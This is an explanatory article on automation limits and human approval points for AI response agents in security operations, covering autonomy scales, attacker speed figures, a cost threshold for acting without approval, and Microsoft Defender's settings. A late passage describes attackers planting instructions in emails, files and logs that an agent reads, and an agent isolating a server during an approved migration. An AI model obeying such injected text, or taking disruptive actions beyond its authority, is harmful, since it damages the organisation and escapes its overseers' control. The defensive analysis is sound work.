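# Customer-set limits on AI agents in security incident response

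## Response agents, automation limits and approval points

A response agent is an AI system that investigates computer security alerts, chooses its own steps, and can propose or carry out actions against an attack, such as cutting a laptop off from the network or disabling an employee's account. Vendors sell these agents to security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. The customer can usually decide some of what an agent may do alone. An automation limit is a rule that sets which actions may run without a person's approval, and under what conditions. An approval point is a step in the response where the system waits for an authorised person to accept or reject an action.

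Customer-set limits balance the risk of an agent acting too slowly against the risk of it acting wrongly. An intruder with a stolen password can get from a mailbox to a file server while an alert waits in a queue. But an agent that disables the wrong account stops somebody's work, and the disruption is much wider if that account runs the payroll software. Vendors claim that customers who set the limits themselves get a fast response and keep control. How far that is true depends on who decides what at each step of a response, so this section follows one response from the start.

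### One suspicious login

In a fictional but ordinary case, somebody signs in to a payments clerk's account at 02:12 with the correct password, from a country where her employer has no staff. At 02:15 the same person adds a mailbox rule that forwards her invoices to an outside address. At 02:17 a script starts on her office laptop, which she left running.

Several tools detect these traces. A security information and event management (SIEM) system gathers logs from across the network and raises an alert when activity breaks a rule or departs from the usual pattern. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software monitors the laptop and can contain it. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes extended detection and response (XDR) as an extension of EDR that combines endpoint data with data from other environments.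 With XDR, an analyst can see the login, the mail rule and the script as one case.

Incident response starts with triage. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, recommends a preliminary review to verify that an incident has occurred, then an estimate of its severity and urgency. Most alerts have a harmless explanation, although the exact share is uncertain. Mohsin and colleagues put false alarms at 80%, 90% and "up to 99%" in different parts of the same paper. They also cite a survey in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. This workload helps explain why vendors applied their agents to triage first.

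Investigation establishes what happened, in what order, and on which machines. It also includes checking other likely targets for the same signs, and NIST warns that a team that skips this may not notice the incident continuing elsewhere. Here an analyst would want to know how the intruder got the password and, if the clerk typed it into a fake login page, who else received the same email.

Containment stops the attack from spreading. The team disables the account, ends its open sessions and isolates the laptop. Remediation then removes the attack's causes and effects. Somebody deletes the script and the forwarding rule, resets the password, pulls the phishing email out of other mailboxes and perhaps rebuilds the laptop. NIST divides this last stage into eradication and recovery, and it lists disabling a breached account under eradication. At 02:20, though, the team disables the clerk's account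 to shut the intruder out, so here it counts as containment.

The stages overlap in practice. Waiting to contain an intrusion until the investigation is finished gives the intruder more time, but containing it immediately means acting on less evidence. NIST acknowledges that responders sometimes delay containment deliberately to watch an attacker and learn more, and calls the delay potentially dangerous. Setting an automation limit is partly a way to decide in advance when to contain an intrusion.

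### From playbook to agent

Software has carried out response actions for years without AI agents. The older technology is security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR). The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) defines it as software that applies predefined "playbooks", which dictate some of the actions to take when a specific event occurs. In the clerk's case, a playbook might disable the account and open a ticket if a sign-in comes from an unlisted country and a new forwarding rule follows within ten minutes.

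Wrong containment predates AI agents, and badly configured playbooks already cause it. The Australian guidance warns that a misconfigured SOAR may mistake regular behaviour for an incident, isolate the source and disrupt services. It advises that these platforms usually do not suit organisations without an experienced security team or an established SIEM.

An agent adds the ability to choose the next step. If it finds the forwarding rule, it might look for the page where the clerk entered her password, then search for other employees who visited that page. If it finds a travel booking instead, it might close the alert. Nobody wrote either path down beforehand. CrowdStrike (2025), a large US security vendor, announced something close to this in April 2025 for its Charlotte AI product, which generates and answers successive investigative questions based on its own findings. In the same announcement,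 the analyst prompts the system to continue after the initial questions, so the investigation is less independent than the announcement's word "autonomously" implies.

The two designs can also be combined. CrowdStrike lets customers place a language model inside a SOAR workflow. In its example, the workflow takes the triage result and the model decides, based on company policy, whether to contain a device. The steps around that decision are fixed.

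*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) stresses the difference between automation, which executes predefined tasks, and autonomy, which adapts to situations its designers never programmed it for. It warns that an organisation that mistakes an automated tool for an autonomous one may reduce oversight when it is most needed. The paper is mostly about penetration testing, where testers attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses, but the warning also applies to incident response.

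A security team can check a playbook by reading it, but it can't read an agent's investigation in advance because the agent chooses its steps as it goes. The team can still decide beforehand what the agent may do in response to its findings, to which machines and accounts, and on how much evidence, which is why limits are attached to response actions.

### What each action interrupts

The actions themselves are few, and most of them leave something running.

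| Response action | What it interrupts | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a device | The device's network connections | Its link to the security service and, in a selective mode, email and chat |
| Disable an account | New sign-ins and new access tokens | Sessions already open |
| Revoke sessions | Silent renewal of access, so the user must sign in again | Access tokens that have not expired, and some applications' own sessions |
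| Block an address | Traffic to or from that address | The attacker's traffic through any other address |
| Quarantine a file | Use of the file on that device | Anything the file did before |
| Quarantine an email | Recipients' access to the message | The consequences of a link that somebody has already clicked |

Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* says that a fully isolated device stays connected to the Defender service, which continues to monitor it. Red Canary's *Response Actions for Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* is less exact, describing full isolation as preventing all network activity. An analyst can reconnect the device through the same menu used to isolate it. If the device is offline when the isolation command is sent, the service retries for up to three days.

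Isolating a device can also disrupt systems well beyond the intended target. Isolating a server that runs Microsoft's Hyper-V, which hosts several virtual machines on one physical machine, blocks traffic for all of them. Devices that reach the internet through a web proxy may fail to recover from full isolation, so Microsoft recommends the selective mode for them. The effect of an "isolate" action can therefore range from trivial to very disruptive, and it can't be judged from the action's name.

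Disabling an account may not lock an intruder out immediately. When a user signs in through Microsoft's identity service, the service issues an access token, which opens the application, and a refresh token, which obtains the next access token. Disabling the account and revoking its refresh tokens prevents renewal, but an existing access token lasts one hour by default. If the intruder obtained one at 02:12 and the team disabled the account at 02:20, the intruder could keep reading mail for another 52 minutes. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), a countermeasure guide from the US cybersecurity agency, treats access tokens as impossible to revoke. Microsoft describes an exception for applications that support continuous access evaluation, a feature that can invalidate tokens in near real time. Some browser applications also issue their own session tokens, which Microsoft's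 identity service cannot revoke directly.

So "contained" may mean that the command was issued, even if the intruder still has access. A team estimating the benefit of acting without approval should count from the moment the intruder loses access.

### Approval, supervision and review

A person can approve an agent's action in advance, supervise it as it happens, or review it afterwards. If approval is required, an agent that asks at 02:20 whether to disable a clerk's account must leave the account open until the night analyst replies. Under supervision, the agent disables the account at once, and the analyst, who is watching, can step in. Under review, the agent disables the account and somebody examines the decision in the morning or at the end of the month.

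An analyst supervising an agent can hardly intervene while it disables an account, because that takes only moments. In practice, the analyst can only undo the action afterward, which helps only if they see it soon. Supervision is more useful in a long response, where the analyst can let the agent isolate one laptop and stop it before it isolates forty.

Mohsin and colleagues use the terms human-in-control, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop for roughly these positions, but Mayoral-Vilches counts even later review as having a human in the loop. "Human in the loop" is therefore ambiguous in a sales document, and a buyer should ask whether the person acts before or after an account is disabled.

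On top of the roles Mohsin and colleagues build a scale of five levels, adapted from the SAE standard for automated driving:

- Level 0: analysts do everything by hand, from reading raw logs to blocking addresses.
- Level 1: the software scores alerts and recommends steps, and an analyst makes each decision.
- Level 2: the software runs routine work and prepares a response, then waits for explicit approval before critical actions.
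- Level 3: the agent carries out defined tasks alone, such as removing phishing emails or isolating compromised machines, and analysts supervise and handle the exceptions.
- Level 4: the agent manages whole incidents, including recovery, while analysts audit its decisions and set policy.

The paper's heading for Level 3 is "human-in-the-loop", but the text under it describes a person on the loop, so the paper's descriptions are a safer guide than its labels.

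The authors also express autonomy as a number *A* between 0 and 1:

*A* = 1 − (λ₁*C* + λ₂*R*)(1 − *T*)

*C* is the task's complexity, *R* is its risk, *T* is analysts' trust in the system, and the two λs are weights. The human share is 1 − *A*. With both weights at 0.5, blocking a known malicious address might score 0.2 for both complexity and risk and 0.9 for trust, which gives *A* = 0.98, or Level 4. Investigating a previously unknown exploit might score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, which gives *A* = 0.28, or Level 1. These inputs are made up, but the results fall within the paper's ranges for the two tasks (0.8 to 1.0 and 0.1 to 0.3).

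This formula is reasonable for ranking tasks but has a serious fault as a rule for setting limits. If trust reaches 1, the second bracket becomes zero and *A* equals 1 whatever the risk, so a fully trusted agent could shut down a hospital's main server without asking. An agent with a good record takes wrong actions less often, but each one does just as much harm, so a sensible policy would restrict the most damaging actions however well the agent has performed.

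The scale is still useful if applied to actions rather than products. In the paper's example of Level 2, a SOAR platform starts to isolate endpoints when it detects malware but waits for confirmation before isolating critical servers or privileged accounts. If the customer lets it isolate ordinary laptops without confirmation, the same product works at Level 3 when isolating a clerk's laptop and at Level 2 when isolating the payroll server. The level can also depend on what triggers the action. An analyst can isolate a device by hand in Microsoft Defender, and Microsoft has also added device isolation to attack disruption, the built-in function that acts automatically during an attack.

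### What "final decision" can mean

On 13 February 2025 CrowdStrike released Charlotte AI Detection Triage, which classifies endpoint alerts as true or false positives, ranks them and recommends a course of action. In the launch post, CrowdStrike wrote that analysts "retain control over final decisions", and that "customer-defined bounded autonomy" lets organisations set when and how automated actions occur. In a press release the same day, it described the customer's authority as extending "from triage to final response". Other companies have since adopted the phrase "bounded autonomy" for agents that act only within customer-set limits.

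In Security Boulevard's *CrowdStrike Charlotte AI Detection Triage Aims to Boost SOC Efficiency* (2025), CrowdStrike field technology chief Cristian Rodriguez said that SOC teams can set confidence thresholds, the scores a detection must reach before an action may run automatically, and can control the workflows that follow. Elia Zaitsev, the company's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2025) that CrowdStrike wants to use humans "as the guardrail, as the check and balance".

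The claim that organisations set the limits and analysts keep the final decisions combines two things that can occur separately. A manager can set a limit months in advance that leaves the analyst on duty with very little to decide. "Final decision" can mean the verdict on the alert, permission for the action, or the power to reverse it.

The verdict is the judgement of whether the clerk's login was an attack. According to CrowdStrike's press release, Charlotte AI already makes some of these judgements by itself, filtering out false positives and closing low-risk alerts. Rodriguez points out that analysts can review every such decision, but if the agent had closed the clerk's alert at 02:13, somebody would have needed a reason to reopen it.

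Permission is harder to define, because a person can give it for one case or for a whole class of cases. An automation limit gives permission for a class. With CrowdStrike's own SOAR tool, a customer can automate the containment of a system based on Charlotte AI's findings, without an analyst approving each case. CrowdStrike can fairly say that a human decided, but the person who wrote the rule had never seen the login in question. NIST expects an organisation's incident policy to name the roles that may disconnect or shut down equipment. It asks organisations to consider automatic containment for some actions, and recommends more firmly that incident handlers be able to select and perform containment by hand.

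Reversal is the power to release an isolated laptop or restore a disabled account. It is valuable, and it is the easiest of these powers for a vendor to provide because it doesn't delay the response during an attack. But it depends on somebody noticing the mistake, and it restores access without undoing consequences such as a missed payment run.

An analyst can hold any one of these powers without the others. An analyst who approves an isolation after reading only the agent's summary gives permission but relies on the agent's verdict. One who arrives at 08:00 to find the clerk's account already disabled can only reverse that action, though a vendor could still describe that analyst as having the final decision.

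## How long a response can wait for an analyst

An approval point gives an intruder time to act while the system waits for an answer. To judge how much harm that delay could do, a security team needs to know how quickly attackers do serious damage and how quickly its own analysts reply. Vendors publish many figures on both, but they don't all measure between the same events, and most of the figures come from companies that sell automation.

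### How fast intruders move

The most quoted measure is breakout time, which CrowdStrike (2026) defines as the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. Before that move, isolating one machine or disabling one account may be enough. CrowdStrike puts the average for criminal groups in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. It says the average was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. Its press release for the same research also reports an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes of first access. CrowdStrike does not give the number of intrusions behind the average in either text.

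ReliaQuest, another security vendor, uses the same definition and reports a similar average of 34 minutes, based on "thousands of incidents" from 2025 (Feminella and Keyes, 2026, *Speed Wins When Identity Fails*). The fastest breakout it recorded took 4 minutes, about nine times as long as CrowdStrike's fastest. A record like this depends on one unusual case and tends to get more extreme as a company looks at more cases, so it's a poor basis for a policy.

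Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) reports slower intrusions, based on a stated sample of 661 cases that the company's responders handled between November 2024 and October 2025. The median intruder took 3.4 hours to go after Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts and permissions across a network. The median dwell time, or how long an intruder stays inside before somebody notices, was three days. The gap is partly because Sophos measured the time to Active Directory, and an intruder can reach a second machine well before trying the directory. Also, 84% of the cases were at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees.

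Security vendors use "fastest" differently. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) covers more than 750 major incidents, and the company gives 72 minutes from first access to data theft "in the fastest attacks". The fastest theft ReliaQuest reported took six minutes.

Breakout time also doesn't account for attacks like the one on the payments clerk, whose intruder could read invoices in her mailbox without touching a second system. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes criminals who phone employees, pose as IT staff and take over the one login that opens all their work applications. One group went from account takeover to data theft in under five minutes without needing to move anywhere else.

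Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time between one criminal group's break-in and its hand-off of the victim to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group often installs the second group's tools during the original infection. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, warns that "minor" alerts can therefore quickly become major compromises, which is a problem if analysts leave minor alerts until last. Yet the median dwell time in Mandiant's cases rose from 11 days to 14, largely because of long espionage operations and North Korean IT workers.

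The most useful number for setting a limit would be the share of intrusions that do serious damage before an analyst could answer. A security team can't calculate this share from only the average and fastest times, but it can make a rough estimate from its own past incidents by comparing when the damage began with when an analyst first opened the alert.

### How fast analysts answer

Much of the time it takes to respond to an alert can pass before an analyst looks at it. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for Prophet Security, which sells AI investigation software. Respondents said that an analyst picks up an alert after 55 minutes on average (median 23), and that a thorough investigation then takes another 75 minutes on average (median near 45).

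Kohgadai compares these times with CrowdStrike's 29-minute breakout time and concludes that a team needing half an hour per investigation is too slow. The comparison is inexact because breakout time starts at first access, while pickup time starts at the alert. The alert may come much later, so defenders could have less time than the comparison suggests. But the comparison could also make defenders look slower than they are, because the survey averages cover alerts of every kind, and an analyst can isolate a laptop long before finishing a thorough investigation.

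Studies of the work itself found shorter times. In the user study in *SherAgent* (2026), analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate a high-severity alert. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports times for 108 tickets in a working SOC, measured from when an analyst loaded the ticket into an AI assistant until the analyst closed it. Two analysts had medians of 9.9 and 7.6 minutes, and had estimated that the same work took 10 to 20 minutes and 15 minutes, respectively, by hand. The saving is uncertain because the comparison is between measured times and estimates from memory, for only two analysts.

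*From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security operations, explains some of the spread. SOCs have no standard way to measure analysts' effort, and most industry figures give elapsed time rather than working time.

Elapsed time is what matters for an approval point. If the survey's median pickup time and *SherAgent*'s range held for the same team, an answer would arrive 33 to 43 minutes after the alert. That is longer than CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes, and most of the range is longer than ReliaQuest's 34 minutes. A team with somebody watching the queue might answer in five minutes, while one that goes home at six might take fourteen hours. Sophos found that attackers deployed 88% of ransomware outside business hours. A single response time hides this difference, so a team should estimate the wait separately for each shift.

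Vendors' comparisons of people with automation need the same care. ReliaQuest's *Threat actors achieve lateral movement in as little as 4 minutes* (2026) compares containment within 4 minutes, using AI and automation, with "up to 16 hours" by hand. Feminella and Keyes give 4 minutes as an average for the company's customers, so the comparison is between an average for automation and a worst case for people.

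### 128 seconds at QNET

Microsoft published a more detailed case in 2026, from a direct-selling company called QNET that has a small SOC. A user had opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code from the attacker. Defender's attack disruption then isolated the device without anybody's approval:

- 09:23:20: two detection engines raised alerts within the same second.
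- 09:25:02: Defender finished correlating the alerts and chose isolation.
- 09:25:16: Defender started the isolation playbook.
- 09:25:28: the device was off the network.

Even with no person involved, deciding what was happening took 102 of the sequence's 128 seconds, or about 80%. Starting the playbook took 14 seconds and the isolation took 12.

An approval point would have added its delay after 09:25:02, when Defender first had an action to propose. If an analyst had then taken five minutes to approve the isolation, it would have happened at about 09:30. With the survey's median pickup time of 23 minutes, it would have happened at about 09:48.

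Nobody knows whether those extra minutes would have mattered at QNET. Microsoft writes that the delay from a human in the loop "could have been the difference" between a contained attack and stolen credentials, but nobody tested how an analyst would have handled the same attack. An analyst watching the queue at 09:23:20 might have seen two serious alerts on one device and isolated it by hand before Defender produced its verdict, while one in a meeting might have found the alerts an hour later. It is also unknown how fast the attacker would have moved, because the isolation cut the attack short.

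The 128 seconds also start at the first alert. In Microsoft's timeline, the user opened the file sometime between 08:30 and 09:22, and by 09:22 the program had fetched a payload and prepared to survive a restart. A separate table in the same account puts the opening at about 09:23:20. If the timeline is right, the attacker had between one and 53 minutes on the device before the count began, and breakout time would include those minutes.

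This example is a single success chosen by the vendor, so it doesn't show how often the same function isolates the wrong device or fails to act during a real attack. It is decent evidence that Defender can isolate a workstation in about two minutes, but it shows very little about what customers gain over relying on a competent analyst.

### An attacker with accounts to spare

Responding quickly helped less in a ransomware attack that Microsoft described in March 2026. The attacker, who had targeted a large educational institution, already controlled one domain administrator account, which has power over nearly every machine on a network, and was working from a computer that Defender didn't monitor. On the first day the attacker explored the network, and Defender raised alerts. On the second day the attacker obtained additional privileged accounts and began moving between machines. Attack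 disruption contained five accounts and blocked thousands of attempts to sign in or reach other systems.

The attacker still held other privileged accounts and came back with them on day five. The attacker tried to switch off Defender's protections through Group Policy, which Windows administrators use to change settings on many computers at once. Defender then temporarily stopped new policies from spreading. About ten minutes later the attacker created another policy to distribute the ransomware, but that policy reached no machines. Ransomware sent directly over the network did encrypt some devices, although Microsoft says Defender fully protected roughly 97% of those the attacker tried to encrypt.

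The time a person had to act during this attack ranged from days to minutes. Defender raised alerts a day before it contained any accounts, and three more days passed before the ransomware. In that time, an analyst with a normal queue could have found the unmonitored computer or reset every privileged password. On day five, though, ten minutes separated the attempt to disable Defender from the attempt to spread ransomware, and a response that had to wait for approval could easily have come too late.

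Microsoft had reported similar behaviour in 2023. In a Sunday evening attack on an engineering company, the intruders tried to encrypt devices about half an hour after their activity began. Defender had contained the account they were using, so they returned later that day with other accounts. In another attack that year, Defender contained an administrator account, and the SOC then had to end the intruder's sessions on two servers and disable the account centrally.

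The benefit of acting immediately is limited to what that particular action changes. Containing one of six stolen accounts may delay a ransomware attack by a few days or a few minutes, so a team that counts the entire cost of the attack as the saving will automate too much.

### A rule for acting without approval

A simple calculation can combine these considerations. Let *p* be the probability that an alert concerns a real attack, *L* the extra loss if the response waits for an analyst, and *C* the loss from wrong containment. Assume for now that immediate containment prevents all of *L* and that the analyst always reaches the right answer in the end.

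If the agent waits, the expected cost is *pL*, because a false alarm does no harm while it sits in a queue. If the agent acts, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*, because containment only does unnecessary harm when there was no attack. The agent should therefore act at once if

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the threshold. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) similarly treats triage as a cost-sensitive decision, because missing an attack and investigating a false alarm are not equally harmful.

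To estimate *L*, a team can multiply the chance that an attacker gets further during the wait by the damage that would follow. If half of attackers would reach a second machine before the analyst replies, and the extra cleanup costs $40,000, *L* is $20,000. The table shows the rule applied to two invented examples, an office laptop and a payment service account (an account that software uses to send payments), each at more than one value of *L*.

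| Case | *C* | *L* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop at night | $500 | $20,000 | 2.4% |
| The same laptop, with an analyst who replies in five minutes | $500 | $1,000 | 33% |
| Payment service account | $200,000 | $20,000 | 91% |
| The same account, if the intruder can use it to steal money during the wait | $200,000 | $2,000,000 | 9.1% |

The laptop's threshold of 2.4% is very low. At that level, the agent would isolate 41 laptops to catch one attack, and the 40 mistakes would cost $20,000, as much as the one correct isolation saves. Most security teams would dislike this, with good reason, because employees who keep losing their network connection will start to work around the security software. That is a reason to set *C* higher. But a team that demands 95% confidence before isolating an ordinary laptop overnight is implicitly assuming that a wrong isolation costs 19 times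 as much as the delay.

The threshold for automated action on the same laptop should also be much higher when an analyst is available, so an automation limit that is right at 02:00 may be too loose at 14:00.

VentureBeat recommends always requiring human approval before containment in high-severity incidents. By this rule, severity alone doesn't justify waiting for approval, because a more dangerous attack raises *L*, which lowers the threshold and favours acting sooner. Approval is worth waiting for when *C* is high. VentureBeat's advice works if severe incidents mostly involve systems that are expensive to stop, but then the policy should name those systems. Otherwise the agent may have to wait for permission to isolate a single laptop that is spreading ransomware.

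A manager can do this calculation long before an attack. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes an "action envelope", a class of actions that an accountable person authorises in advance for when there is no time to ask. Each action must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. The agent needs approval for any other action, and if there is no time to get approval, it may not take that action.

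Reversibility also matters in the cost rule, because it reduces *C*. If the help desk can reconnect a laptop in ten minutes, disconnecting it by mistake costs little. But the two approaches can give different answers. At *p* = 99%, the cost rule favours disabling the payment account immediately, since waiting costs $19,800 on average and acting costs $2,000. If the organisation can't tolerate even a brief stop to payments, the envelope doesn't allow this. The customer gives up some expected savings but doesn't have to trust the 99% estimate.

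### When the analyst can be wrong

The assumption that the analyst always gets the answer right makes waiting look better than it is. Suppose instead that the analyst recognises a real attack with probability *s*, and wrongly contains a harmless account with probability *f*. Let *M* be the loss if the analyst dismisses a real attack, which will usually be much larger than *L*. The agent should now act at once if

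*p*[*sL* + (1 − *s*)*M*] > (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*C*

The left side grows because the analyst now misses some attacks, and the right side shrinks because the analyst would have made some of the same wrong containments anyway.

Suppose an analyst reviewing the payment service account correctly identifies 90% of real attacks and 90% of false alarms, and dismissing a real attack costs $500,000. Waiting during a real attack then costs $68,000 on average instead of $20,000, and the threshold falls from 91% to 73%. This still assumes that nobody mistakenly releases the account after the agent has correctly contained it. An analyst who would dismiss a real attack might well make that mistake too, which would raise the threshold again.

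If an analyst approves every request, *s* and *f* both equal 1, the right side becomes zero, and waiting only delays a containment that will happen anyway. Since the analyst provides no real check, the agent has to weigh containing the account against leaving it alone, which gives a threshold of *C* / (*C* + *M*), or 29% here. Below that, the agent shouldn't send the request.

It is hard to say how close real analysts come to this. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), a summary of research by the security training institute SANS, reports that 79% of SOCs use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Elastic warns that without such a workflow, confident, well-formatted output goes unchallenged. The worry is plausible, but adoption figures don't measure how often analysts approve a wrong action. A team can measure this in an exercise by mixing known false alarms into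 approval requests and counting how many its analysts approve.

### Where the rule breaks down

The calculation depends on an accurate *p*, and a confidence score is often a poor estimate of *p*. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that about nine in ten alerts scored at 90% are real attacks.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a small simulation of software acting on such scores. The simulator used a language model's verdicts on 73 attack cases from two days of data. A policy that isolated anything the model called malicious with at least 0.8 confidence took 16 actions a day, 2 of them against harmless activity. Raising the threshold to 0.95 left 14 actions a day, 1.3 of them wrong. That is an error rate of about 9%, whereas calibrated scores would give at most 5%. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few errors,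 but a customer who chose 0.95 expecting at most one mistake in twenty could have seen nearly twice that rate.

In the same simulation, a person who reviewed every alert contained 32 attacks, with a median time of 28.7 minutes. The 0.8 policy contained only 17, with a median of 8.9 minutes, partly because the agent closed some real attacks as benign. The cost rule does not cover this case, because it assumes that an alert below the threshold goes to an analyst. If the agent can close the alert instead, nobody may ever look at it, and the possible loss is *M* rather than *L*. Permission to close alerts therefore needs its own limit.

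An agent can also reason well from incomplete evidence and still be wrong. *SecODD* (2026) describes an agent that notices software renaming masses of files on an important server, as ransomware does, and isolates the server. The activity is an approved data migration, and the isolation disrupts a service that customers use. The paper recommends reducing the agent's authority when it lacks information about planned changes, and requiring two independent signs of ransomware before containment. But two signs can have the same harmless cause, since a migration may both rename files and rewrite them at high speed. Microsoft calls the two engines that raised the QNET alerts independent, but both were analyzing the same burst of activity on one device.

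Mistakes with a shared cause also make *C* unreliable, because the rule counts the cost of each action separately. If a faulty detection update flags 400 laptops in a minute, every isolation could pass the 2.4% test even though losing all 400 at once would cost far more than 400 times $500.

Attackers can also influence the evidence. An intruder who knows which behaviour triggers containment can avoid it, or produce it deliberately from somebody else's account. If an intruder convincingly imitated an attack from the payment service account, the company would do itself $200,000 of damage by disabling it. Attackers can also write instructions into the emails, file names and logs that an agent reads. CrowdStrike reports that attackers injected malicious prompts into legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations in 2025. Those prompts generated commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency,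 so they aren't evidence that anyone has manipulated a response agent, but the technique would be similar. An agent's past accuracy offers limited protection, because an attacker can search for cases where the agent is wrong. For an action as costly as disabling the payment account, at least some of the evidence should come from a source the intruder can't write to, such as a phone call to the account's owner.

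## Finding out what already runs without approval: Microsoft Defender

A team that has worked out when automatic action is worthwhile may find that its software has been taking such action for years. An administrator who has since left may have chosen the settings, or they may be the vendor's defaults. Microsoft Defender, for example, has two separate mechanisms that can act without approval. Automated investigation and remediation cleans up malicious files and emails, while attack disruption cuts off the devices and accounts an attacker is using. They follow different rules, but an administrator who finds the settings for one can easily assume they cover both.

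### Five levels of automatic clean-up

An automated investigation usually begins with an alert. Defender examines the device, judges which files are malicious and selects a remediation, such as quarantining a file. The device's automation level determines whether that step needs approval. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* lists five levels:

| Level | What runs without approval | What waits |
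|---|---|---|
| Full | Remediation of anything Defender judges malicious | Nothing |
| Semi, approval for core folders | Remediation of files outside the operating system's folders | Files in core folders, such as the Windows folder |
| Semi, approval for non-temp folders | Remediation of files in temporary folders | Files anywhere else |
| Semi, approval for all folders | The investigation only | Remediation of any file |
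| No automated response | Nothing, and the investigation doesn't run either | Nothing, because Defender proposes nothing |

A request that nobody answers expires after seven days, and Defender then treats it as rejected. A team that never opens its queue therefore rejects every remediation awaiting approval by default. Even with "no automated response" selected, the antivirus software on the same device may still block files.

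Administrators apply a level to a device group, which they can define by conditions that a device must match. A newly built server may therefore have a level that nobody chose for it. The levels appear in the "Remediation level" column of the device group settings in the Defender portal.

The default depends partly on the age of the tenant, which is the customer's own instance of Microsoft's service. Among tenants with no device groups, those created on or after 16 August 2020 default to full automation, and older ones default to requiring approval for all folders. Defender for Business, the edition for smaller companies, uses full automation, which customers can't change. Microsoft also raised the default from semi to full for customers who had opted into public previews, as it announced in *auto investigation & remediation*, so reading the column is safer than relying on the tenant's age.

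Microsoft recommends full automation for everyone, and reports that customers using it had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than customers on lower levels of automation. Some of that difference may come from teams that let approval requests expire. The comparison also leaves out how often Defender removed harmless files, which a customer deciding whether to require approval would want to know.

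Defender has separate settings for email. It groups similar suspicious messages into clusters, and customers can choose types of cluster to remediate without approval, such as messages that share a malicious file. Clusters of more than 10,000 messages still wait for review. This is an action cap, a limit on how much automation may affect at once, but it is high. At a company with 3,000 mailboxes, Defender could remove three messages from every mailbox without reaching it.

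### How attack disruption chooses its targets

Attack disruption covers a whole incident rather than one file. According to Microsoft, it combines signals from devices, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, identifies the assets that the attacker controls and is using to spread, and acts on those assets. In the payments clerk's case, the foreign login, the forwarding rule and the script would together have to be convincing evidence of one attack. Defender might then disable her account and isolate her laptop, but leave alone a colleague who had only received the same phishing email.

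The models that make these judgements include graph models, decision trees, neural networks and small language models. Unlike with a SOAR playbook, customers don't write the rules. Microsoft sets the confidence level at which Defender acts, and its configuration guide describes no way for customers to change it.

The main actions are easy to confuse:

- **Contain device:** other devices running Defender refuse traffic to and from the suspect device.
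- **Contain IP address:** protected devices refuse traffic from the address of a device that Defender doesn't manage.
- **Contain user:** protected devices refuse the account's attempts to connect, but the account remains enabled in the company's identity system.
- **Disable user:** Defender suspends the account itself, in Active Directory, in Microsoft's cloud identity service Entra ID, or in both.
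- **Isolate device:** the suspect device cuts off its own network connections, except to the security services it needs.

Microsoft added isolation, the newest of these, to attack disruption as a preview in May 2026. It is limited to workstations that run Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's device security product, and ends automatically if nobody ends it sooner. *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026), an independent analysis by trackr.live, says that containing a laptop in a coffee shop does little because no other Defender devices are nearby to block its traffic, whereas isolation works anywhere. It also says that the preview is on by default for eligible tenants, but this is based on Microsoft's usual rollout pattern, so customers should check their own tenants.

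Defender can also predict where an attack may go next and restrict likely targets before the attacker reaches them, which Microsoft calls "predictive shielding". One such action, which Microsoft made generally available in March 2026, contains users whose exposed credentials an attacker might reuse. In November 2026, Microsoft's *defender news* announced a preview of "vulnerability shielding", which restricts access to systems with unpatched flaws. Before an attack, Defender proposes these restrictions and waits for approval. During an attack, it applies them automatically by default, so an inventory that lists vulnerability shielding only as requiring approval would be wrong.

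The actions Defender can run also depend on what the customer has installed. To disable an account held in Active Directory, Defender needs a sensor on the domain controller, the server that manages such accounts. Microsoft says attack disruption can act on a device whatever the state of its Defender antivirus, including passive mode, which companies use when another vendor's antivirus is the primary one. Defender could therefore contain a device even at a company that considers it a backup product.

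### Why "semi" doesn't mean "ask first"

Setting the device group for the finance department's laptops to "Semi, require approval for all folders" doesn't ensure that a person approves every action on them. In the June 2026 version of its configuration guide, Microsoft says that the semi level allows attack disruption "without the need for manual approval". To exempt a device group from automated containment, the customer must choose "no automated response".

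A possible reason is that the levels are named after folders, and isolating a laptop doesn't change a file in any of them. Still, most people would expect isolation to need approval more than quarantine does, because it is more disruptive. If the clerk's laptop were in this group, Defender would have to wait up to seven days for permission to quarantine the script, but it could isolate the whole laptop immediately.

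Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* makes the mistake easier to make. It tells administrators to configure attack disruption for a device group by choosing one of the same five levels, and says "approval for all folders" requires approval for all remediation actions. That may be literally correct, since isolation is containment rather than remediation. But the guide doesn't mention the exception, so an administrator who read only this guide could reasonably conclude that isolation would wait for approval.

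None of the five levels makes attack disruption wait for approval. The customer can only let it act or exempt the group. Exempting the group also turns off automated investigation there, so the team loses help with routine alerts to prevent an occasional isolation. Microsoft's advice to use this setting for only a limited number of devices is therefore sensible.

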